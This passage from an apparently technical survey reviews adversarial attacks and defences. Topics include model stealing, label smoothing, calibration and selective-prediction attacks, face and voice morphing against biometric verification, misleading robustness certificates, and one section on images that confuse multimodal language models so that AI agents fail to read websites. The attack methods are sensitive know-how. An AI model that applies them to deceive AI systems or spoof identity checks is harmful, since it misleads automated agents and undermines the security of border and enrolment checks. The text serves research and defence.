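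These methods are hard to compare with newer ones. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of them on image classifiers. They found that only a small fraction of the attacks on image classifiers are comparable, because the attackers differ in what data they have, what the target returns and whether they know its architecture. Papers had studied some combinations of these conditions only once or twice, and others never. They consider the lack of comparable results a particular obstacle to developing defences. The three usual measures of success are the clone's accuracy, its agreement with the target, and how often adversarial examples made on the clone also fool the target. None of these is the clone's own robust accuracy, so a paper can report all three without showing whether the attack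 copied the target's robustness.

### Training towards higher entropy

If learning to be less certain were enough to make a network robust, developers could skip adversarial training. Two common methods encourage lower certainty. Entropy maximisation rewards the network during training for spreading its probability across the classes. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target from 100% and shares the difference among the other classes.

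In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues combined label smoothing or a penalty on large logits with random noise, and reported robustness that often exceeded that of adversarial training. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), a label-smoothing strength of just 0.01 raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a one-step attack from 6.1% to 38.3%. Gains under attacks with several steps were more gradual. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) then concluded that the protection was incomplete and that attackers could break it with larger steps, restarts and different starting points.

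Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how much of the protection remains. They trained small convolutional networks with strong smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the target was about 33% for the correct class and 7.4% for each of the others, a logit gap of only 1.5. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | 10 steps, budget 8/255 | 40 steps, budget 8/255 | 40 steps, budget 16/255 |
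|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Entropy maximisation | 94.7% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Label smoothing | 95.2% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial with entropy maximisation | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 88.3% | 53.2% | 44.8% | 18.3% |

Each step was a tenth of the budget, so ten steps reach the edge of the budget only if they all point the same way. Against this ten-step attack, label smoothing looks almost as good as adversarial training. With 40 steps, its accuracy falls below the 10% expected from random guessing.

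Two further tests confirm that gradient-based attacks missed weaknesses in the networks trained only for uncertainty. Adversarial images made using only a standard network reduced the entropy-trained network's accuracy to 13.3%, while the ten-step attack with full access to the entropy-trained network left it at 37.5%. More access should make an attack stronger, so the gradients must have been misleading. Jin and colleagues also took images on which a gradient attack had failed and tried 10,000 random changes on each. This caused misclassifications for 6% of the images with entropy maximisation and 15% with label smoothing, but none with adversarial training, whether or not it included the entropy term.

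The combination with adversarial training held up better. Entropy maximisation added about 3 points at the budget used in training and 9 points at twice that budget, and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. When Jin and colleagues adapted the attack to the smoothed targets, the advantage at the larger budget was still 7 points. On CIFAR-100, the entropy term raised accuracy under the 40-step attack at 8/255 from 19.6% to 26.1%. Smoothing doesn't always help adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that smoothing the labels a classifier had assigned to extra images made the network less robust. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of any benefit for current models is uncertain.

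The measurements by Jin and colleagues also show a problem with the distance estimates described earlier. They estimated the distance by dividing the logit gap by the gradient-based maximum change in the logits per unit change in the input, and compared this estimate with accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.5. The last column shows how far the logits departed from a linear approximation, relative to the change the approximation predicted.

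| Training | Average logit gap | Estimated distance | Accuracy under attack | Departure from linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.55 | 0.19 | 0.3% | 4.4 |
| Entropy maximisation | 1.31 | 2.81 | 16.6% | 52.5 |
| Adversarial | 6.12 | 0.64 | 59.1% | 4.6 |
| Adversarial with entropy maximisation | 1.12 | 2.99 | 61.4% | 5.4 |

Entropy maximisation alone increased the estimated distance to the boundaries about 15-fold, to more than five times the size of the attack, yet the attack still succeeded on most images. The gradients near each image had become small, but the network was so curved that they were a poor guide to its behaviour a short distance away. Even with adversarial training, the estimated distance grew almost fivefold while accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. A line search is therefore essential before reporting a distance for networks trained towards uncertain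 outputs.

The clones of Yuan and colleagues became robust when these networks did not, probably because the clones' labels came from a robust target. Those labels show which side of the boundary each input belongs on. An entropy term only makes a network less confident, and contains no information about where the boundary should be.

### Lowering confidence without changing the label

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which ranges from 0 to 1. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

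*Calibration Attacks* describes an underconfidence attack, which minimises the gap in probability between the predicted class and the next most probable class, accepting a change only if the label stays the same. The attack moves the input towards a two-class tie with whichever other class is easiest to reach, and stops just before the boundary. The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 100%. The maximum miscalibration attack combines the two, lowering confidence on images the classifier gets right and raising it on those it gets wrong.

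In theory, the combined attack can raise the calibration error to 1 − a/C, where a is the accuracy and C the number of classes. Wrong predictions made with full confidence each contribute an error of 1. A correct prediction contributes most when its confidence is as low as possible, which is 1/C, so it contributes 1 − 1/C. The total is

(1 − a) + a(1 − 1/C) = 1 − a/C.

For a CIFAR-100 network with 88.1% accuracy, the maximum error is 0.99, which would require every correctly classified image to be tied among all 100 classes. If those images were instead tied between exactly two classes, with all the probability on those two, the error would be 0.56. The attack on a ResNet-50 reached 0.61, slightly more than two-way ties would give, probably because some probability went to other classes. Searching for larger ties could raise the error further, and ten-way ties on every correctly classified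 image would give 0.91.

The researchers ran the attack as a score-based search on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used the datasets CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| Dataset | ResNet-50: before → after | ViT: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.064 → 0.616 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.137 → 0.415 |
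| GTSRB | 0.019 → 0.419 | 0.040 → 0.519 |

Accuracy didn't change. The underconfidence attack accounted for most of the increase in calibration error, and on CIFAR-100 it alone raised the ResNet-50's error to 0.540, with a median of 43 queries per image. The overconfidence attack raised it only to 0.124, because an accurate and already confident network has little room to become overconfident. Lowering confidence also took fewer queries. For CIFAR-100 images that the ViT classified with about 90% confidence, cutting confidence by 10 points took a median of 9 queries, while adding up to 10 points took 884.

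These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones, but how much harder depended on the detector. On CIFAR-100, a detector that examines how an image's internal activity relates to that of its neighbours ranked an ordinary attacked image above a clean one 90% of the time, but an underconfident one only 54% of the time, close to chance. For a detector based on the distance from the training data in the network's internal activity, the same figure fell only from 99.8% to 90.2%. This fits the earlier finding that a similar measure separated adversarial digits from ambiguous ones.

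Averaging several networks doesn't reliably prevent the damage either. The researchers used gradients to make underconfident images for the ViT, then showed them to an average of the ViT and the ResNet-50. The calibration error rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, but average confidence fell from 92% to 64%. Since the calibration error stayed small, accuracy must have fallen about as far as confidence. This could happen because the attack fixed the labels of the ViT but not of the average.

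The next table compares defences against the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: error before → after | ViT: accuracy | ViT: error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 → 0.606 | 93.5% | 0.064 → 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.643 | 93.8% | 0.014 → 0.568 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 → 0.431 | 88.6% | 0.066 → 0.519 |
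| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 → 0.504 | 92.2% | 0.026 → 0.537 |
| Misleading the attacker's queries | 88.0% | 0.038 → 0.225 | 93.8% | 0.106 → 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 → 0.218 | 93.8% | 0.044 → 0.137 |

Temperature scaling, the standard way to calibrate a network, uses one softmax temperature for all images and gave almost no protection. Training on calibration attacks is the closest test of whether a network benefits from learning on boundary inputs, because the underconfident half of the training images lie near two-class ties. It helped less than ordinary adversarial training but reduced accuracy less. The difference in protection was larger on Caltech-101, where the attacked ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 0.264 after training on calibration attacks and 0.079 after adversarial training. In three of the most robust published CIFAR-100 networks,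 the attack raised calibration error from between 0.14 and 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.25, but these networks were only 62% to 69% accurate.

The two strongest defences adjust the scores after the network has computed them. One alters the scores to misdirect attackers who search with queries. Nothing in its design suggests that it would protect against an attacker who has the network's gradients. The other, compression scaling, which the researchers propose, moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range. This works because most predictions are correct, so high confidence is usually justified. But it can't distinguish attacked images that the network still classifies correctly from images that are hard enough to justify low confidence, so it raises confidence on both.

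### Reversing which predictions look reliable

Many systems use confidence to decide when to answer, which is called selective prediction. For example, a hospital might accept a classifier's most confident 80% of predictions and send the rest to a doctor. The share of inputs the system answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. A useful confidence score gives mistakes the lowest scores, so selective risk falls as coverage decreases.

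Galil and El-Yaniv attack this ranking in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). Their attack takes one signed gradient step, which lowers the model's confidence if its prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker needs the correct labels or another model that predicts them well.

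The attack was tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and the budget is for colour values between 0 and 1. In the black-box setting, the attacker saw only labels and took gradients from a group of other ResNet-50 networks.

| Network | No attack | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
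| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% | 12.7% |
| Average of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 27.9% |

No network's accuracy changed. With the larger white-box budget, almost all of EfficientNet-B0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong, although the network still classified 77.7% of all images correctly.

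Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their figures support this only for the larger white-box budget. At the smaller budget, adversarial training roughly halved the damage. The adversarially trained network also came from a method meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, so it may not represent networks trained mainly for robustness. Averaging several networks also helped clearly at the smaller budget but little at the larger one.

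The smaller budget is hard to exploit in practice. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image, so saving the file would erase it. The larger budget is about 1.3 steps, but the attack often had to halve it to preserve the label, and the average change on ResNet-50 was 0.0022, just over half a step. Saving the images would therefore probably remove some of the reported damage, though a slightly larger budget could make up for that.

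More elaborate confidence scores were vulnerable too. SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% on the images it accepted. The attack raised this to 7.7% when it targeted the extra output, and to 8.3% when it targeted the ordinary softmax score. An attacker therefore may not need to know which score the system uses.

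This attack moves correct predictions toward the boundary and wrong ones away from it, so only the first half creates boundary inputs. But a search for ties could do much of the damage alone. If every correct prediction ended at an exact tie, its confidence could not exceed 50%, and every mistake with higher confidence would rank above it. Rescaling that preserves the order of confidences, as compression scaling is apparently meant to, can't repair this. It can make the average confidence match the accuracy, but every mistake keeps its place in the ranking. Researchers testing a defence should therefore report selective risk as well as calibration error.

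### Confusing multimodal language models

Multimodal language models take images and text and write a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so each token acts as a class. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, change an image to raise the entropy of the reply's first token, averaged over four small open models. They aim to stop automated agents from reading a website, and they suggest that site owners could use such images as a defence.

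The attack uses only the 50 highest logits and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so the largest possible entropy is log 50, or about 3.9. Using only the top five tokens made the images less effective on other models, and using the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable. The original screenshot gave an entropy below 0.6 on every model.

The table shows how many times higher the entropy was than with the original screenshot or random noise, whichever gave the higher value. Each figure is the average for the best of three step sizes. In the transfer tests, the researchers made the image on two models from one family and tested it on a model from another family.

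| Setting | Any change allowed | Change of at most 0.01 per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, whole image | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Unseen model, whole image | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Same models, patch covering 9% of the image | 3.1 | – |

The effect was strong on the models used to make the image but weak on others, and it almost disappeared with the small budget. With no limit on the change, the commercial models GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro described scenes that weren't there in at least some settings, while Grok 4 refused to answer and Gemini 3.0 recognised the image as noise. With the small budget, every commercial model described the website correctly.

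The unlimited images look like coloured noise, so a false description shows that a model invents content when there is none, not that the attack hid real content from it. Plain random noise might produce some of the same descriptions, but the paper doesn't report that comparison for the commercial models, which were current in late 2025. The attack also hasn't been shown to work after images are compressed or resized, which the paper leaves to future work.

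Unlike a tie among chosen classes, this goal doesn't let the attacker choose the 50 tokens, and the set can change as the image does. High entropy among them may also mean very little. A model can split its probability among "The", "This" and "A" as the first word while having little uncertainty about the image's content. It can also choose its first word almost at random and then fluently describe a nonexistent scene. The researchers saw both incoherent repetition, typically at the highest entropies, and coherent inventions.

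To create a tie between cat, dog and fox in such a model, one could prompt it for a one-word answer and minimise the cross-entropy between its answer probabilities and a target of one third for each animal. The program would have to add up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "cat" and "Cat", and handle answers that take several tokens. The tie would be visible in the answers only if the model samples from its probabilities, in which case repeated questions should produce each animal about a third of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, it will keep giving the same answer.

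### What boundary inputs add to ordinary tests

An ordinary adversarial test counts wrong labels, so it misses any failure that doesn't change the labels, such as the distorted confidence rankings that Galil and El-Yaniv's attack produces. Low-confidence predictions can also cause harm even when the labels are correct. If a system sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a person, an attacker who can push images towards ties between classes can overload that person. A test for this would count how many images fall below the threshold at a given perturbation budget.

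Boundary inputs can show which classes a network confuses, as in the searches with Mimicry. They can also help detect small changes to a network that leave its accuracy almost the same, because the network's outputs on these inputs shift. Ordinary adversarial inputs that lie deep inside the wrong class are much less useful for either purpose.

The main objection is that these inputs reveal the shape of a model's decision boundaries more than its real failures. Even a perfect classifier has boundaries if it uses more than one label, so finding a tie doesn't show that anything is wrong. For an ambiguous picture, a tie may be the best answer. Natural images also seldom lie near such ties, as Booth and colleagues found with the MNIST test images. Measures of boundary shape can mislead badly, as the distance estimate did for the network trained with entropy maximisation alone.

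The copying experiments are some evidence against the objection. A clone that learned the target's labels on boundary inputs also acquired most of the target's resistance to attack, so the location of the boundaries affects behaviour that matters. The objection is strong when the test is meant to estimate how often a classifier will fail on ordinary photographs, since it is better to collect real images with low confidence and check the error rate. It is much weaker for security, because an attacker can choose unnatural inputs, and for systems that act on confidence, because a near-tie has consequences even if the label is right. In those cases, the most informative result is the harm that follows from the ties, such as the error rate among accepted predictions or the number of images sent to a person, measured at a stated budget and on saved files.

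## Uses in spoofing research

Spoofing means getting a system to accept something false. In biometrics, which recognises people by their faces, voices or other traits, this is usually a false identity, as when a border gate mistakes one traveller for another. Tests for this kind of spoofing count how often the wrong person gets in. Spoofing can also produce a false assurance, as when a classifier mislabels an image and issues a guarantee that makes the wrong label look safe. Tests for this count how often a wrong label carries a guarantee.

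None of the studies below searches for a tie among three or more classes. Morphs, biometric samples made to match two or more people, come closest because the ideal morph of two people is equally similar to both. Master faces, which match many people, only have to pass many separate acceptance tests. The false guarantees come from inputs placed far from any boundary.

### Why a tie is not enough

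Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) distinguish two forms of face recognition in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. Identification assigns a face to one of many known people, while verification decides whether two images show the same person. If an identification system accepts only predictions with at least 90% confidence, it rejects an image tied 50/50 between Alice and Bob. A tie among more people gives each of them an even lower confidence score.

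A verification system compares a sample with one claimed person at a time, rather than dividing probability among people. A network turns each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers usually scaled to length 1. The system compares this with the template, the embedding stored for the claimed person, and accepts the sample if the similarity reaches a threshold. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With a threshold of 0.44, a sample with cosines of 0.8 to Alice's template and 0.5 to Bob's passes as either person, although it is much closer to Alice's. A sample with a cosine of 0.3 to each template is equally close to both but fails both tests.

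The threshold also limits how many people one sample can match. Suppose k unit-length templates are at right angles to one another. Their sum, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 1/√k with each template, which is 0.71 for two people, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. No point can have a cosine above 1/√k with every template, because its squared cosines with k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. At a threshold t, one sample can therefore match at most 1/t² people, which is five at 0.44, two at 0.6 and one at 0.75. For two people, *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) uses the same normalised sum of the embeddings as its target.

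A softmax output can hide this limit. The normalised mean of nine perpendicular templates has a cosine of 1/3 with each of them. If an identification network multiplies each cosine by 64 to get a logit, those nine people get logits of about 21. Even if a million other people have logits of 0, the nine share more than 99.9% of the probability, with 11% each. This nine-way tie scores very well on any measure of evenness or mass, yet a verification system with a cosine threshold of 0.44 rejects the input for all nine people.

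Right angles are a reasonable first assumption for strangers. *ArcFace* (2018), a widely used method for training face recognition networks, models identities as spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. People who look alike are easier to combine. If every pair of templates has cosine c, the normalised mean has a cosine of

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

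with each. For c = 0.2, this never drops below 0.447 however large k becomes, so a threshold of 0.44 no longer limits the number of people.

In practice, the morph also has to match new photos. Suppose two photos of the same person have a cosine of 0.8, and photos of different people have a cosine of 0. A morph halfway between one photo of Alice and one of Bob then has a cosine of 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 with a new photo of either. The cosine falls to 0.46 for three people and 0.40 for four, so at a threshold of 0.44 a morph can match only three people instead of five.

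### Faces that match many people

Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, come closest to optimising one sample for a chosen set of many people. They look for a point in the embedding space that lies within the acceptance threshold of as many of these people's templates as possible, and can also require it to stay away from other people's templates. They then use the network's gradients to change a photo slightly until its embedding is close to that point. The search scores a point by the number of templates it matches, with a small extra term for distance, so its similarities to those templates needn't be equal.

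One test of the method used FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015, and one photo of each of 5,749 people. Nine altered photos of Albert Einstein together matched 58.5% of these people, an average of at least 374 per photo. Nine faces from an earlier method matched 43.8%. The threshold for a match was a distance of 1.055, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.44. At that threshold, a photo could match at most five people if their templates were at right angles to one another, so FaceNet must place the templates of many different people close together.

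*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) notes that earlier master-face attacks relied on such clusters, and analyses how much one face could cover without them. Nazari and colleagues also expect that better networks will take more attack images. The 58.5% is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The threshold was meant to accept one stranger in a thousand, but Nazari and colleagues set it using only 1,100 pairs of different people, so it was also imprecise. They left testing whether the altered photos also match other pictures of the same people to future work.

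### Voices and faces that match two people

A morph is most useful to an attacker at enrolment, when a system stores its reference sample. If a passport contains a morph of two people's faces, both people may be able to travel on it. A candidate for an online language test could enrol a blended voice so that an accomplice can take the test.

In *Voice Morphing*, Pani, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested the second case. They averaged the embeddings of two speakers and generated speech from the average with a speech synthesiser tuned to that pair. They selected the 100 most similar pairs from the 96,580 possible among 440 speakers, then kept 43 pairs that shared no speakers with one another. They made 100 morphs per pair, 4,300 in total, and tested them on two speaker recognition systems. The false match rate in the table is the share of comparisons between different people that a system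 wrongly accepts.

| System | False match rate | Genuine samples accepted | Morphs matching both speakers | Pairs with at least one successful morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1% | 98.9% | 91.2% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.1% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 95.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.01% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| x-vector | 1% | 88.2% | 82.1% | 93.0% |
| x-vector | 0.1% | 78.6% | 39.0% | 86.0% |
| x-vector | 0.01% | 68.5% | 4.3% | 9.3% |

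Stricter thresholds stopped most individual morphs. On ECAPA-TDNN, lowering the false match rate from 1% to 0.01% cut their success by 70 percentage points and reduced genuine matches by less than 6 points. But 81% of the pairs still had at least one morph that worked, so stricter thresholds would hinder an attacker who can test samples in advance much less. The tests favoured the attacker because the researchers chose unusually similar voices and used ECAPA-TDNN itself to find them. Only 7.6% of the morphs fooled both systems at a false match rate of 0.1%.

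Cosines from different systems aren't comparable. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.46 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.96 for x-vector. By the formula above, a two-person morph can reach 0.96 only if the two speakers' embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.84. Since 39% of the morphs passed, x-vector evidently gives different speakers very similar embeddings, so the assumption that these embeddings are at right angles fails for that system.

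Recent face morphs succeed more often. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested 5,483 morphs from six methods on four face recognition systems. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, between 71% and 99% of the morphs matched both people, depending on the method and system. Older methods align features such as the eyes and mouth before blending the two pictures, while newer ones blend the faces inside a generator.

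In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) blend two identity representations and use a generator to produce the resulting face. On FEI, a set of photos of 200 people, 98.7% of their morphs fooled all three commercial systems tested at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. On a set of synthetic faces, 97.6% fooled at least one system but only 63.6% fooled all three. Averaging the identity embeddings directly, as the geometry suggests, worked slightly worse than blending them at a later stage of the generator. A midpoint that is ideal in one network's embedding space isn't necessarily ideal for another system, and the generator may not reproduce it accurately.

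### The Ghost Attack

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes a physical way to mix two faces. A sheet of glass between the camera and the attacker reflects an image of another person's face, so the camera records both. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested five face recognition systems using 8,482 video frames and 100 identities. They state that the method is "not a true morph attack", and their results support this, since at most 0.39% of the frames matched both people at a false match rate of 5%.

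The attack made systems accept the attacker as someone else, most often with ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%, where this happened in 32.75% of frames. However, 25.3% of frames matched a third person who wasn't in the image, and only 6.7% matched the projected target. A random stranger should match a given person about 5% of the time at this setting, so 6.7% is barely better than chance. The results at a false match rate of 1% are better evidence of impersonation, because AdaFace and buffalo_l accepted 5.5% and 7.3% of frames as the target, though ArcFace accepted none.

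The study also reports that the attack evades detectors, but the test design weakens this finding. The camera filmed photos on a laptop screen instead of living people. Three detectors meant to catch printed photos, screens and masks accepted 80% to 96% of the attack frames as live. They also accepted 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection, which showed only a face on a screen and should have been rejected. Four morph detectors missed 16% to 61% of the attack frames. The one that missed 61% was a poor detector to begin with, since it also missed all 100 ordinary digital morphs made for comparison.

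### Detecting morphs

Morph detectors come in two types. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the submitted photo. Differential detectors compare the submitted photo with a second photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. A detector can miss a morph or flag a genuine photo, and lowering one error rate generally raises the other. In 2020, NIST found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photos.

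Detectors have improved since then, but single-image detectors still depend heavily on being trained on similar morphs. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on using detectors, Ngan and Grother (2025) report that single-image detectors are often very inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of morph, while differential detectors are more consistent. But a differential detector in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) missed 23 of 40 morphs made by the older technique of aligning facial features, though it caught all 80 from two newer methods. Each newer method was tested with only 40 morphs, so zero misses is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

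Printing and scanning a photo, which some passport offices still require, can remove the traces that single-image detectors need. Paulo and colleagues tested eight detectors trained only on digital images. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photos it wrongly flags; random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Digital images | Printed and scanned at 600 dots per inch |
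|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++, the best | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| FD-MAD | 5.1% | 77.5% |
| Average of all eight | 11.0% | 41.9% |

FD-MAD looks for patterns in fine detail, and it did much worse than guessing after scanning. Between 81% and almost 100% of the morphs still matched both people at a false match rate of 0.1%. SelfMAD++ learned from simulated blending artefacts instead of the output of particular morphing tools, which may explain why it held up best. Training on printed and scanned images would probably help the other detectors, but the study deliberately excluded it. The study also used only one printer and 204 genuine photos.

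Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 photos a day, one of them a morph, and its detector flags 1% of genuine photos. Even if the detector catches the morph, about 100 of the 101 flagged photos will be genuine. Ngan and Grother say that nobody knows how common morphs are, and suggest setting the threshold so that the detector flags no more photos a day than staff can investigate.

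### Other defences

The most direct protection against morphs is to take the photo at the application office in front of a trained official, so that the applicant never submits a file. Ngan and Grother call preventing morphs from entering the system one of the most effective defences. Photo booths that send pictures straight to the agency are a weaker alternative, because someone could hold up a screen showing a morph. The booths need a detector for this, and the Ghost Attack tests are a reason to check that it works. Live capture doesn't remove morphs from existing documents.

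A stricter matching threshold helps less when the two people look alike. In the earlier example, raising the threshold to 0.6 would reject the morph of Alice and Bob, which scores 0.57. If photos of Alice and Bob had a cosine of 0.4 with each other instead of 0, the morph would score about 0.72 and pass. More accurate face recognition hasn't solved the problem either. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading developers' systems miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago but are little or no less vulnerable to morphs.

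Matching scores can still help reveal a morph. In the example, a genuine pair of photos scores 0.8 and two strangers score 0, so a score of 0.57 is suspicious, although ageing or a poor picture can also lower a genuine score. An agency can also search its database of earlier applicants. A genuine renewal should return the same person with a very high score, whereas a morph may return two people with high but reduced scores, and this near-tie helps the agency detect it.

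A system could reject uncertain inputs, for instance by requiring 90% confidence or a clear lead over the second most likely person. This blocks inputs that nearly tie between people, but not unusual inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, submitted random numbers to 16 systems that decide whether a sample belongs to one user. In the worst case, a system with an equal error rate of 3% accepted 78% of random inputs. The region it accepted was far larger than the region that contained the user's real samples. Adding suitable noise to the training data as examples to reject shrank the accepted region, and in 15 of the 16 systems random inputs then succeeded less often than ordinary impostors. A system therefore needs to reject unfamiliar inputs as well as uncertain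 ones. However, if a system rejects uncertain inputs, the attacks on confidence described earlier could get legitimate users turned away.

### Misleading robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of the one it was shown. One way to obtain it, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. For noise with standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

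R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, agreement of 69% gives a radius of 0.25 and agreement of 98% gives about 1.03. At an even split between two classes, p is 0.5 and the radius is zero. An input tied between several classes therefore gets no certificate, and the classifier declines to answer.

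An image can receive a certificate even if its label is wrong or someone has altered it. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with changes that are large in the L2 norm but hard to notice, because they vary smoothly across the image and mostly lighten or darken it without shifting its colours. The changes move the image well inside a wrong class, so that the classifier gives its noisy copies the same wrong label. The table gives the average certified radius.

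| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Altered images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii than the right ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. The researchers tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

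They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies a network by calculating how far a bounded change to the pixels can shift its output. With certificates covering changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, about 28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images got a correct label and a certificate, while about 33% of the altered images got a wrong label and a certificate.

All of these certificates were technically true. If an original image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the altered one has a radius of 0.65 with a different label, the two regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart. The first certificate covered only changes of up to 0.47. The second is not evidence that the altered image is genuine. Certificates are more informative on test images with known labels, where researchers can count how many images the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.
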